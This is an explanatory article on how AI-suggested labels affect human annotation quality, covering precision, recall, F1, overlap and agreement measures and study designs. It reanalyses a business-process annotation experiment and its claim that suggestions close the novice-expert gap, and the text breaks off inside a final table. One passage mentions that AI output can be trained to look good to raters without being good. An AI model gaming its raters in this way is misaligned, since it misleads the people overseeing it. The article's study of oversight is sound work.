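# AI suggestions in human annotation: effects on quality and on the gap between novices and experts

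## Annotation, AI suggestions and measures of quality

Annotation means attaching labels, marks or ratings to data according to written guidelines. An annotator may draw a box around each cyclist in a street photograph, highlight every drug name in a clinical note, or decide whether a comment counts as hate speech. Increasingly, annotators start from a label or mark suggested by an AI model, which they accept, change or reject. Researchers have run controlled studies of how this affects label quality and whether it helps beginners more than experts.

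Most models that classify or extract information learn from examples labeled with the right answers. Testing these models also requires labels, usually ones that experts have agreed on, which researchers call a gold standard. Good labels are scarce because labeling is slow. Neuberger, van der Aa and colleagues (2024), in *Assisted Data Annotation for Business Process Information Extraction from Textual Documents*, describe this problem for software that turns written descriptions of office procedures into flowcharts. The largest dataset for that task holds 45 descriptions. One passage of two sentences and 40 words contains 14 items to mark, and all but eight of the words belong to at least one of them. Experts took up to 25 minutes to label a full description.

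Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, point out that the labels people produce with AI help are used to train later AI systems, so a mistake missed in review can return as a suggestion to the next annotator. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act calls for data that is as free of errors as possible. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, cite this as one reason for their catalogue of 60 measures of data quality in medicine.

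Rating the output of an AI system is also a form of annotation. A rater reads a model's answer and labels it accurate or inaccurate, safe or unsafe, or better or worse than another answer. Developers then train the model towards answers that people rate highly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that if raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. AI models can also be annotators. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats each AI model that judges safety as an annotator and applies the usual agreement statistics to it. When people rate AI output with help from an AI system, research on their annotation is also research on human oversight.

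### Forms of assistance

A suggested label appears beside the item, and the annotator has to decide what to do with it. In the tool that Neuberger and colleagues built, the annotator can confirm a suggestion, edit it, discard it or set it aside for later. A pre-filled label is already in the answer field, so leaving it alone amounts to accepting it. Beck and colleagues call it pre-annotation when a machine labels first and people review. Their participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. The two forms differ mostly in effort, since a pre-filled label takes no effort to accept and at least some to correct.

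Neuberger and colleagues tested a visual aid in which the software draws a diagram of whatever the annotator has marked so far, using BPMN, the standard notation for business flowcharts. If the annotator has missed a step of the procedure, the flowchart has a gap. The aid doesn't propose labels, so the annotator still has to notice the gap and work out which words in the text would fill it.

An AI assistant can also supply evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a rating and a confidence level. The experimenters, who compared ten versions, could show a rater all of this or show only the search results and quotations and leave the judgment to the rater.

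Studies also differ in when readers see the AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, readers were told to look at the AI marks before the original brain images. In other radiology studies, readers answer first and see the AI output afterwards. Results from the two designs are not interchangeable, because only readers who answer first have formed an opinion before they see the AI output.

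### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a clinical note contains 10 drug names. An annotator marks 8 stretches of text, and 6 of those marks are correct. Precision is the share of marks that are right, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of right marks that the annotator found, 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

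Twice the number of correct marks, divided by the marks made plus the marks due, gives the same answer: 12/18.

F1 uses a harmonic mean because it is easy to get high precision or high recall alone. Clark explains in *Information Retrieval*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, that a system gets high recall by returning everything and high precision by returning very little. An annotator who highlighted 200 words, including all 10 drug names in the text, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is about 0.53, which looks respectable, while F1 is about 0.10.

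F1 also depends on what counts as a correct mark. In *Annotated Chemical Patent Corpus*, a mark is correct only if its type, start and end all match the gold standard, so a mark that is one word too long counts as both a false mark and a missed one. *Named Clinical Entity Recognition Benchmark* (2024) also defines a partial match, where the type must be right but the text need only overlap with the gold standard. If one of the two wrong marks in the example above was a drug name with a stray word attached, partial matching would raise F1 from 0.67 to 0.78 for the same annotations. The label "relaxed" gives little guidance about which rule a study uses. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), relaxed scoring ignores the type but requires exact boundaries, which is nearly the reverse of a partial match. F1 scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same matching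 rules.

The gold standard used to measure annotation quality is also made by people. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* includes one study that took a single senior reader's opinion as the truth, twelve that used the consensus of a group, and others that relied on tissue samples and clinical diagnoses. Unlike a consensus, a tissue sample can show that a whole panel of readers was wrong.

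### Overlap of image regions

Marks on images rarely match to the pixel, so researchers measure how much two regions overlap. Intersection over union divides the area that both regions share by the total area they cover. For example, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and an identical box five pixels to the right share 50 pixels and cover 150, which gives 0.33. Becker and colleagues give 0.5 as a common threshold for a match, so this box would count as a miss. After using a threshold to sort the boxes into hits and misses, researchers can calculate precision, recall and F1 as before.

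The same error lowers this measure more for small objects. A one-pixel shift reduces the score to 0.82 for the 10-by-10 box, but to 0.50 for a 3-by-3 box.

Medical papers use other names for many of these measures. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists the synonyms: sensitivity is recall, positive predictive value is precision, the Jaccard index is intersection over union, and the Dice coefficient is F1, counted over pixels when the marks are regions. Either of the two overlap measures can be calculated from the other, since intersection over union equals F1/(2 − F1). The boxes with an intersection over union of 0.33 have an F1 of 0.50.

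### Agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

Often there is no gold standard, so researchers measure how much annotators agree with each other. The percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label dominates. *RedactionBench* (2026), which concerns blacking out private details in documents, gives the example of an annotator who labels every word safe. This annotator would agree with almost anyone, because most words are harmless.

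Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level; a negative value points to systematic disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through two observers, Meg and Owen, who each label ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so their percentage agreement is 60. Between them they used fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ about 44% of the time, and Meg and Owen differed 40% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 before rounding. They did barely better than chance.

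Alpha also handles any number of annotators, missing labels, and rating scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one. It has trouble when nearly all the labels are the same, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* warns. If two annotators review the same 100 answers and each flags a different one as unsafe, they agree on 98% of the answers, but their alpha is slightly below zero. Whether that figure is unfair depends on the purpose, because the annotators never agreed on which answers to flag. Reporting the raw percentage agreement alongside alpha, as that paper does, lets readers see both results.

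When annotators can start and end a mark anywhere in a text, chance agreement is close to zero, and *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities* does not use alpha for that reason. Such projects often treat one annotator's marks as the gold standard and compute the other's F1 against them. Either annotator can serve as the standard, because swapping them exchanges precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged.

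Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that annotators work independently of each other, because otherwise their agreement is no evidence that the labels are reliable. Of their conditions, this one matters most for studies of AI assistance, where annotators may all be influenced by the same suggestions. If they accepted every suggestion, alpha would be 1 however bad the suggestions were. Beck and colleagues raise the same objection to studies that judge pre-annotation by agreement. Researchers who find higher agreement under assistance therefore need to check the labels separately against a gold standard before claiming higher quality.

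### Study designs

Measuring the effect of assistance means comparing assisted with unaided work, and each way of arranging the comparison lets in a different confusion.

In one design, every participant works under every condition. Neuberger and colleagues had four: no help (A), the diagram (B), AI suggestions (C), and both (D). Comparing each person's results across conditions cancels out differences in talent, but not the effect of practice, because people improve as they go. The researchers therefore used a balanced Latin square, a set of orders such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, in which each condition comes first equally often and directly follows each of the others equally often. This spreads the effect of general practice evenly across conditions, but it cannot remove the effect of something participants learn under only one of them. Someone who has just seen good suggestions may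 have learned what a correct label looks like, and will then do better without help, which makes the assistance look less useful than it was. Participants also need new texts for each condition, so a condition can look worse because its text was harder, unless the texts rotate too.

Radiologists tend to use a crossover design with a pause between sessions. In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support*, readers judged 340 X-ray examinations twice. They saw AI output for half of the examinations in the first session and for the other half in the second, at least four weeks later. Because each reader judges the same image with and without AI, reader skill and image difficulty can't explain a difference in results. Readers may remember their first reading, however. The pause should weaken that memory, though a striking case may stay in mind for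 longer than a month.

Swapping the order of unaided and aided reading is essential, because otherwise any improvement from practice looks like a benefit of the software. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* had three radiologists read every scan unaided and then, a month later, with AI. The aided phase also moved suspicious scans to the top of the list, so the sorting, as well as the alerts, could have affected the results. In four of the studies in the cancer review, readers gave an answer, saw the AI output and revised their answer, with no pause between the unaided and aided readings. This also gave them a second look at the image, which might help without any AI.

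Using a separate group for each condition avoids both memory and carry-over effects. Jain and colleagues gave each of their ten versions of the assistant to different raters, and Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 participants to eight conditions. But one group can happen to be more able or more careful than another, and random assignment evens this out only on average, so such experiments need many people. The choice of conditions also limits what can be compared. Participants in all eight of Beck and colleagues' conditions reviewed AI suggestions, so the experiment can compare ways of reviewing but cannot show whether suggestions are better than unaided work.

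### Reliance, bias and complementarity

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion when the person would have done better alone. For example, a rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital agrees when the AI system marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as accurate. Under-reliance means giving a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion. For example, a doctor dismisses the software's mark on a real hairline fracture and records the bone as intact.

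Beck and colleagues count how often annotators leave a wrong suggestion in place (undercorrection) and how often they change a right one (overcorrection). Undercorrection is close to over-reliance but easier to observe. An annotator who would have made the same mistake unaided has undercorrected without over-relying, so telling the two apart requires a comparison with unaided work.

The psychological tendencies of anchoring and automation bias help to produce these errors. Anchoring is the pull of a first proposed answer on a later judgment. For example, an annotator who would have rated a comment's rudeness as 4 on a scale of 1 to 10 might see a suggested 8 and settle on 6, rejecting the suggestion but still moving towards it. Automation bias is the tendency to treat machine output as correct and neglect evidence against it, as when an annotator approves an emissions figure of 12,500 tonnes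 even though the table open on the same screen gives 1,250.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together score higher than either does alone. If the person labels 75 of 100 items correctly and the system labels 80, a joint score of 85 is complementarity. A joint score of 78 falls short because the system's unreviewed labels would have been more accurate, even though the assistance helped the person.

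### Who counts as an expert

Studies that compare novices with experts define "expert" differently. Some mean a person with domain knowledge. Neuberger and colleagues, for example, require an expert to have at least one year of experience in drawing BPMN flowcharts, not in labelling text. In their material, the word "decides" looks like an activity but the guidelines treat it differently, so an experienced process modeller who is new to the guidelines could easily mislabel it. Annotation practice, the habit of applying a particular set of guidelines, is a separate skill that a person can acquire with little knowledge of the field.

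Medical studies often group readers by professional rank. The aneurysm study sorted its nine readers into residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology, board-certified radiologists, and board-certified neuroradiologists. But rank is a rough guide to skill at a specific task. In *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the seven "inexperienced" readers included three consultants, senior doctors who did not read that type of scan. Sorting by rank would have put those three among the experts, which could have reduced the skill gap, the difference in quality between experts and novices under the same conditions.

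## An experiment comparing AI suggestions with diagrams

Neuberger and colleagues asked 31 people to annotate short descriptions of business procedures with no help, with AI suggestions, with a diagram of their own labels, and with both. The suggestions greatly improved annotation quality. The diagram had no measurable effect on quality or on how hard the work felt.

### Marking, grouping and linking

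Participants used the labels from PET, a dataset of 45 process descriptions that Bellan, Ghidini and colleagues present in *Process Extraction from Natural Language Text* (2022). Annotators first mark mentions, the stretches of text that matter to the procedure, and give each a type. One example in the guidelines is "The office sends the forms to the customer by email." Here "sends" is an activity, "the forms" is the object it acts on, "The office" and "the customer" are actors, and "by email" is a further detail. The other three of PET's seven mention types cover conditions and the words that signal a branch, such as "if" and "otherwise".

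The next sub-task is grouping the mentions that refer to the same thing. Suppose the text went on, "It then files them." The annotator would group "It" with "The office" and "them" with "the forms". Otherwise the flowchart would show "It" as a separate department and "them" as a separate set of papers.

Finally, the annotator links the mentions with relations. Separate relations link "sends" to the actor who performs it, the actor who receives the result, the object it uses and the detail "by email". A flow relation from "sends" to "files" records which comes first. The last of the six relation types joins words that belong to the same decision, such as an "if" and its "otherwise".

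Mistakes in the first sub-task carry over into the other two. In *Beyond Rule-based Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction for Process Model Generation*, Neuberger, Ackermann and Jablonski (2023) score automatic labels on this dataset by exact match, so marking "claim" instead of "the claim" also makes every group and relation that includes the mention count as wrong.

### How the software produced suggestions and diagrams

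The suggestions came from three models, one for each sub-task. The model for mentions is a conditional random field, a statistical method that tags every word as the start of a mention, the continuation of one, or neither. It picks the most probable sequence of tags for the whole sentence, so each word's tag depends on the tags around it. When Bellan and colleagues tested such a model on PET, 88% of the mentions it marked were correct, but it found only 63% of those it should have found, for an F1 of 0.74.

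The software grouped mentions with a co-reference resolver, a neural network already trained on other text to find expressions that refer to the same thing. Because the resolver was not trained on business procedures, the software discarded any of its groups that did not match the mentions closely enough. Neuberger and colleagues' 2023 paper reports an F1 of 0.52 for this method when all the mentions are correct. A simpler method, which groups mentions that share words, scored 0.26, partly because it cannot link pronouns to what they refer to.

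Gradient-boosted trees suggested the relations. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For every pair of mentions, the trees use the mentions' types, the distance between them and the types of the neighboring mentions to predict a type of relation or "nothing". "Nothing" is usually the right answer, since PET has 44,708 pairs without a relation and 1,916 with one. The trees reached an F1 of 0.82 with perfect mentions and groups, but only 0.31 with the output of the other two models. Participants in the experiment reviewed the mentions and groups before the relations, which probably kept many of the other models' errors from reaching the trees.

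The researchers trained the models on 36 of the 45 descriptions and kept the rest for the experiment, according to *Extracting Formal Process Model Information from Natural Language Text Descriptions* (Neuberger, 2025), a dissertation that reprints the study. The suggestions were therefore not copies of answers in the training data.

A program drew the diagram without an AI model, by applying fixed rules to whatever the annotator had labeled so far, and redrew it after every change. It first merged grouped mentions and attached conditions to their branches. If an activity had no performer, the program assigned it the closest actor before it in the text. It then created a box for each task, a symbol for each object and a lane for each actor. Last, it drew arrows between related elements and added the names of objects to the task labels, as in "send a mortgage offer".

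### Design

Of the 31 participants, 71% worked in computer science, engineering or mathematics, and 39% had no university degree. They began with a tutorial and a guided practice task without assistance. Each then worked under all four conditions, in an order set by the balanced Latin square, and filled in a questionnaire after each one.

Full descriptions in PET average 168 words, so annotating four of them would have taken a long session. The researchers instead used two-sentence fragments from four descriptions, which they chose by the number and types of mentions and relations in each fragment. Neuberger and colleagues explain how they rotated the conditions but not how they matched the four fragments to them, so differences between the texts could explain some of the difference between conditions. The effect on relations is large enough that this is unlikely to explain the whole result,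 but with only four fragments it could change the numbers noticeably.

### Effects on annotation quality

Suggestions raised F1 by 0.141 (21.4%) for mentions and by 0.224 (38.9%) for relations. Dividing each gain by its percentage gives unaided scores of about 0.66 for mentions (0.141/0.214) and 0.58 for relations (0.224/0.389). With suggestions, both scores were about 0.80. The other scores in the table were calculated from the published differences in the same way. The last row shows the score the suggestions would have received if everyone had accepted them unchanged.

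| Condition | Mentions (F1) | Relations (F1) | Grouping (F1 compared with unaided) | Time compared with unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.66 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Diagram | 0.66 | 0.55 | −0.08 | 68 seconds slower |
| Suggestions | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.07 | 24 seconds faster |
| Suggestions and diagram | 0.79 | 0.75 | +0.04 | 56 seconds slower |
| Suggestions without review | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.11 | – |

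The suggestions alone were slightly better than unaided people at both marking and linking. People who reviewed the suggestions did better still, beating the raw suggestions by 0.100 for mentions and 0.151 for relations. People and suggestions together therefore outperformed either alone, which is called complementarity. However, the experiment used only four fragments of two sentences each, and the score of the unreviewed suggestions depends entirely on how well the models did on those eight sentences.

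The improvement also doesn't show that the participants were good at catching the models' mistakes, because a gain that large can come entirely from adding mentions a model missed. Take a text with 100 mentions and a model with the precision and recall that Bellan and colleagues measured. The model makes about 72 marks, of which 63 are right and 9 wrong, and it misses 37 mentions. An annotator who leaves all nine wrong marks in place and adds just 15 of the missing mentions raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.83, which matches the gain in the experiment. Adding what a model missed is a different skill from rejecting what it got wrong, and rejecting errors matters most when people oversee AI output. The researchers logged every suggestion that a participant discarded and every label that a participant added, but they did not analyze those logs in the paper, so the study gives no rate of over-reliance.

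Another part of the gain may come from labeling conventions. When Bellan and colleagues built PET, three experts labeled each text, and a script then corrected their labels, for instance by adding missing articles to actors and removing words like "must" from activities. So even experts did not always follow these conventions. The suggestion models learned from the corrected labels and would tend to propose "the office", with its article. An unaided participant who marked only "office" would lose the point under exact matching, despite understanding the sentence. More consistent labels are still a real benefit to someone building a dataset, but not all of the improvement should be read as better judgment about the procedures.

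A score of 0.80 is close to the level at which experts agree with each other. Before the experts who labeled PET met to settle their differences, their labels matched with an F1 of 0.846 on mentions and 0.809 on relations. The comparison is loose because the experts labeled full descriptions, while the participants labeled selected fragments. Still, it suggests that the assisted scores had little room to improve, particularly on relations. Some of the categories are vague. Experts agreed at 0.912 on which words were activities but at only 0.373 on which counted as further details.

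The study provides little evidence on whether suggestions help or hurt grouping. On average, each fragment had only one group to find, and the annotator had to include every mention in it to score anything. With a standard error of 0.097, the study could easily have missed a true effect of 0.15. The suggestions were also weakest on this sub-task, scoring about 0.11 lower than people did unaided. Participants still scored slightly higher with the suggestions than without them, so there is no sign that poor suggestions lowered their scores, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out.

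### Workload and time

The researchers measured workload with four scales from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was. Suggestions alone lowered frustration by 51.0%, mental demand by 34.6% and effort by 34.2%. Frustration had the largest percentage drop partly because it started lower than mental demand. The percentages imply that frustration fell from about 40 points to 20, while mental demand fell by more points, from about 71 to 47. Participants also felt less uncertain about their answers, most of all when they had both suggestions and the diagram (down 44.8%). This was a good result here because their scores also rose, but wrong suggestions could reassure people just as much.

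With the diagram alone, all four ratings improved by between 3.5 and 5 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

People were not significantly faster with suggestions than they were unaided. The only clear difference in time was that they took about 91 seconds longer with the diagram than with suggestions. In *GAIDA*, Mesabah, Elhosary and colleagues (2026) found much larger savings on scanned forms and shop receipts. Reviewing labels from a language model took up to 73.7% less time than assigning them by hand, even though the model's labels had an F1 of only 0.79 on the forms and 0.87 on the receipts. But that study had a single annotator, who always did the manual pass first and saw the same images again a week later. The annotator also had the correct answers on display and worked until the labels matched them. This held quality constant and removed the need to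 decide what the right label was, so the measured times mostly reflect entering or changing labels.

Neuberger and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves, and could stop when they were satisfied. If most of the time goes into reading and deciding, a suggestion saves only the time spent clicking, which an annotator may then use for checking or for finding more mentions. That would make the two results compatible. A project with hard labeling decisions should probably not expect suggestions to cut its labeling time by three quarters.

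### Why the diagram may not have helped

The experiment rules out a large benefit from the diagram, but not a small one. For mentions, the estimated effect was zero with a standard error of 0.037, so a gain of up to about 0.07 remains plausible. For relations, the estimate was slightly negative, and a gain of up to about 0.07 is again plausible. The suggestions produced much larger gains. When participants had both the diagram and the suggestions, they scored slightly lower and took about 80 seconds longer than with suggestions alone, although neither difference was significant.

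One possible reason is that the diagrams were poor. Neuberger and colleagues acknowledge problems with the diagrams' structure, accuracy and labels. *TeaPie* (Neuberger, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) presents the annotation tool, and the text of that paper in Neuberger's dissertation calls the drawing program "a very rough prototype" that sometimes produces confusing or incomplete flowcharts. In the questionnaire, 12 of the 31 participants did not find the diagram useful. *A Universal Prompting Strategy for Extracting Process Model Information* (Neuberger, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) includes a flowchart that a closely related program with the same three stages generated from an insurance text. The researchers had to tidy the layout by hand and move one task that the program had given to the wrong person.

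Many participants also could not read BPMN, the diagram's notation, well. Nineteen of the 31 had no experience with it, so the diagram gave them one more thing to learn. The tool's developers found that the diagram was most helpful to people who knew BPMN, because they could compare it with the flowchart they expected. If unfamiliarity with BPMN were the main problem, experienced modelers should have scored higher with the diagram than without it. The published results compare experts with novices under each condition, but do not give the diagram's effect on experts alone.

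A third limitation is that the diagram contains only what the annotator has already found, which better drawing and more training would not change. Some omissions leave a visible gap, such as a task that no arrow leads to. But if the annotator overlooks a whole step, the program draws the remaining steps without it, and the flowchart can look complete. The rule about the closest actor can also hide a mistake by producing a correct diagram from an incorrect annotation. In the sentence about the forms, an annotator who forgets to link "sends" to "The office" will still see the task in the office's lane, because the office is the nearest actor to the left.

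Even when the diagram shows a gap, the annotator still has to find the missing words, while a suggestion marks them and gives the label. The suggestions also add information from 36 labeled descriptions. Because the diagram only rearranges what the annotator has entered, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the visual format, and we can't learn much about that format from it. A fairer test would be to draw a flowchart from the models' suggestions and show it next to the annotator's own.

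The short fragments may also have put the diagram at a disadvantage. An annotator can keep track of every step in two sentences by rereading them. An overview should help more with a full description of about nine sentences, where the two halves of a decision may be far apart. It is still unclear whether it would help enough to justify the extra time.

### Follow-up work and newer models

The suggestions came from models of an older design than today's language models, and better models were available by the time the study came out. *A Universal Prompting Strategy* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same three sub-tasks, giving it three labeled examples. GPT-4o scored 0.74 for mentions and 0.74 for grouping, while in the same comparison the conditional random field scored 0.69 for mentions and the resolver scored 0.52 for grouping. For relations, GPT-4o scored 0.89. The paper compares that with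 0.72 for an older system of hand-written rules, but the gradient-boosted trees had reached 0.82 when given perfect mentions and groups. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken it.

The gain from suggestions would probably be larger with a model of that kind, especially for grouping, where the old suggestions were worse than unaided people. Complementarity is harder to predict. Participants improved on suggestions with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.70, which left plenty of omissions for them to find. Stronger suggestions would contain fewer errors, and the remaining ones would tend to be difficult, so reviewers might add little or make some correct labels worse. Researchers would have to measure this again for each new generation of models, with the unreviewed suggestions as a comparison.

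The follow-up work does not report such an experiment. TeaPie keeps the three older models, which need little computing power. Its developers say they plan to try other ways of generating suggestions because language models do better. They also plan to improve the diagrams and to automatically measure agreement between annotators, which shared suggestions can inflate.

### The claim about novices and experts

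Neuberger and colleagues also conclude that assistance closes the gap between novices and experienced modelers, which would let projects recruit annotators from a much wider pool. They compared the 10 participants who counted as experts with 18 novices. Unaided, the novices scored significantly lower on both mentions and relations. The difference was no longer significant when participants had suggestions, the diagram or both, and the researchers infer that each of these three forms of assistance can close the gap. This is surprising for the diagram, which did not raise participants' scores overall.

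## How to tell whether the gap between novices and experts has closed

Neuberger and colleagues base their claim that assistance closes the gap on eight significance tests, one for mentions and one for relations under each of the four conditions. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if novices and experts were really equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-values were 0.032 and 0.042 without assistance, and above 0.05 in all six tests with assistance. These results don't show that the gap closed, because none of the tests compares the gap between conditions.

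### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

The statisticians Gelman and Stern described this mistake in *The American Statistician* in 2006, pointing out that a large change in significance can come from a small change in the thing being measured. A post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example in which one experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 10. Only the first effect is statistically significant. But the difference between the effects is 15, and its standard error is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 because both estimates are noisy, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

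*Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* (Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston, 2017) gives an invented example that is closer to the annotation study. Two groups of trainee doctors take a test twice. Their scores differ by 0.91 points the first time (p = 0.037) and 0.93 points the second (p = 0.116). The gap grew very slightly, but anyone who looked only at significance would report that it had disappeared. The scores were more spread out the second time, which made a gap of the same size harder to detect. A direct test of whether the gap changed finds no significant difference (p = 0.950).

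Researchers often make the mistake of testing two groups separately and treating different p-values as a difference between the groups. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, found this mistake in 111 of 200 articles whose titles announced an effect that differed by sex. Reading a non-significant result as "no difference" is even more common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, estimate that this happens in between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss such a result.

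### Testing the change in the gap

The right test compares gains. For each person, subtract the unaided score from the assisted score. Then subtract the experts' average gain from the novices' average gain:

$$\Delta = (\text{novices assisted} - \text{novices unaided}) - (\text{experts assisted} - \text{experts unaided})$$

Suppose that with AI suggestions, novices' F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.78 and experts' from 0.74 to 0.82. Novices gained 0.18 and experts 0.08, so the gap shrank by 0.10. Statisticians call this difference in gains an interaction between experience and assistance. Calculating each person's gain before comparing the groups usually makes the estimate more precise.

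The estimate also needs a confidence interval, a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval around 0.10 ran from 0.03 to 0.17, the gap almost certainly shrank, but with an interval from −0.04 to 0.24, it might not have changed.

In this example the gap has shrunk, but novices are still 0.04 behind. Showing that the remaining gap is too small to matter takes a different method, equivalence testing, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. Researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest gap they would consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. If both are significant, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. If the interval contains zero but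 also extends past the margin, the result is inconclusive. Researchers who only want to know whether novices are worse need just one of the two tests.

The hard part is choosing the margin below which a difference is too small to matter. In a made-up example in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) compares the heart rates of deer and ignores differences below 10 beats a minute, since they are within the error of biologists' energy estimates from heart rates. An annotation project could set the margin at the typical difference between two experts' scores. It could also base the margin on how much quality it would give up for annotators who are cheaper and easier to find.

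### How large a gap the study could detect

Whether a test detects a real difference depends on the number of people. The chance that it does is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 18 people in one group and 10 in the other, the smallest gap that gives 80% power is about

$$(1.645 + 0.842) \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.98$$

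standard deviations. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of scores within a group, 1.645 is the cut-off for significance, and 0.842 is the extra distance needed to pass that cut-off 80% of the time. A correction for small samples brings the answer to about 1.0. A gap of one standard deviation is large, with the average novice scoring lower than about 84% of experts. If the real gap were half that size, the test would miss it about two times in three.

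Without assistance, the gap between novices and experts on mentions was about 0.77 standard deviations, using the conversion described below. If that was the true gap and assistance did not change it, each assisted test had about a 40% chance of being non-significant. A few non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that the gap closed.

Showing equivalence takes even more people. According to Lakens, an equivalence test needs 28 people per group to reach 80% power with a margin of 0.8 standard deviations, and 70 with a margin of 0.5. A margin of 0.8 would be useless here because the gap without AI suggestions would already fall within it.

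### The reported results again

Neuberger and colleagues compared novices with experts and reported t values, but not each group's average score. A t value is the gap divided by its standard error, so it can shrink because the gap narrowed or because the scores varied more. Multiplying t by √(1/18 + 1/10), or 0.394, gives the approximate gap in standard deviations. In the table, a positive gap means the experts scored higher.

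| Condition | Mentions: t | Mentions: gap | Relations: t | Relations: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −1.950 | 0.77 | −1.800 | 0.71 |
| Suggestions | 0.023 | −0.01 | 0.664 | −0.26 |
| Diagram | −1.166 | 0.46 | −1.182 | 0.47 |
| Suggestions and diagram | −1.463 | 0.58 | −0.590 | 0.23 |

With suggestions alone, novices matched experts on mentions and scored a little higher on relations, which is what one would expect if the gap had closed. But these estimates are imprecise. At the usual 5% level, the mentions result rules out only a remaining gap of more than about 0.7 standard deviations, which is barely smaller than the unaided gap. The relations result rules out a remaining gap of more than about 0.4 standard deviations.

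With the diagram, experts still scored almost half a standard deviation higher than novices on both sub-tasks. The gap for mentions narrowed from 0.77 to 0.46, but the average score did not change, so if the narrowing was real, novices gained about 0.11 standard deviations and experts lost about 0.20. That would be a poor reason to recommend the diagram, and chance is a simpler explanation for the narrower gap.

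The combined condition is the hardest to reconcile with the claim, because it included the same kind of suggestions and still left an estimated gap of 0.58 on mentions. Perhaps the diagram helped experts, who could read the notation, more than novices. The difference between this condition and suggestions alone is also small enough to be noise, in which case these estimates can vary that much by chance.

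The proper interaction test requires the correlation between a person's scores under two conditions, which the paper doesn't report. Assuming a moderate correlation of 0.5 and the same spread of scores under every condition gives a rough estimate. The test statistic for the change in the gap must exceed about 2.06 to be significant in a two-sided test. Under these assumptions, it would be 1.97 for mentions and 2.46 for relations with suggestions, 0.78 and 0.62 with the diagram, and 0.49 and 1.21 with both. If the scores were uncorrelated, all six numbers would be about 30% lower and none would be significant. So there is some evidence that suggestions narrowed the gap, mainly for relations, and almost none that the diagram did. In their conclusion, Neuberger and colleagues credit only the suggestions, which fits these numbers better than their earlier claim about all three forms of assistance.

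The size of the starting gap between novices and experts is poorly known. The researchers corrected their comparisons between conditions for the number of tests they ran, but not their comparisons of novices with experts. Even correcting for only the two comparisons made without AI suggestions would double those p-values, to 0.064 and 0.084. Experts were probably still better, since one would expect that before seeing any data.

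The stated split also covers only 28 of the 31 participants, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other three. One of the eight tests, for relations with the diagram, has 28 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size and can't be more than 26 for 28 people. Neuberger and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could check how the participants were split and run the interaction test.

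### How the average can hide a gap

Even a properly tested closed gap may not mean that novices have become as good as experts. Suppose each item has one right answer and the AI system's suggestion is right with probability q. A person's assisted accuracy A is then

$$A = q \times (\text{accuracy when the AI is right}) + (1 - q) \times (\text{accuracy when the AI is wrong})$$

In a hypothetical case, the AI's suggestions are right 80% of the time. Without them, a novice gets 60% of the items right and an expert gets 85%. If both accept every suggestion, both score 80%. The 25-point gap has closed, but 5 of those points come from the expert getting worse, and the other 20 come from the novice accepting the suggestions, not from better judgment.

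More realistically, both people sometimes reject a suggestion. For example, the novice might correctly label 95% of the items the AI gets right and 25% of the items it gets wrong, while the expert might correctly label 97% and 60%.

| | AI right (80% of items) | AI wrong (20% of items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.810 |
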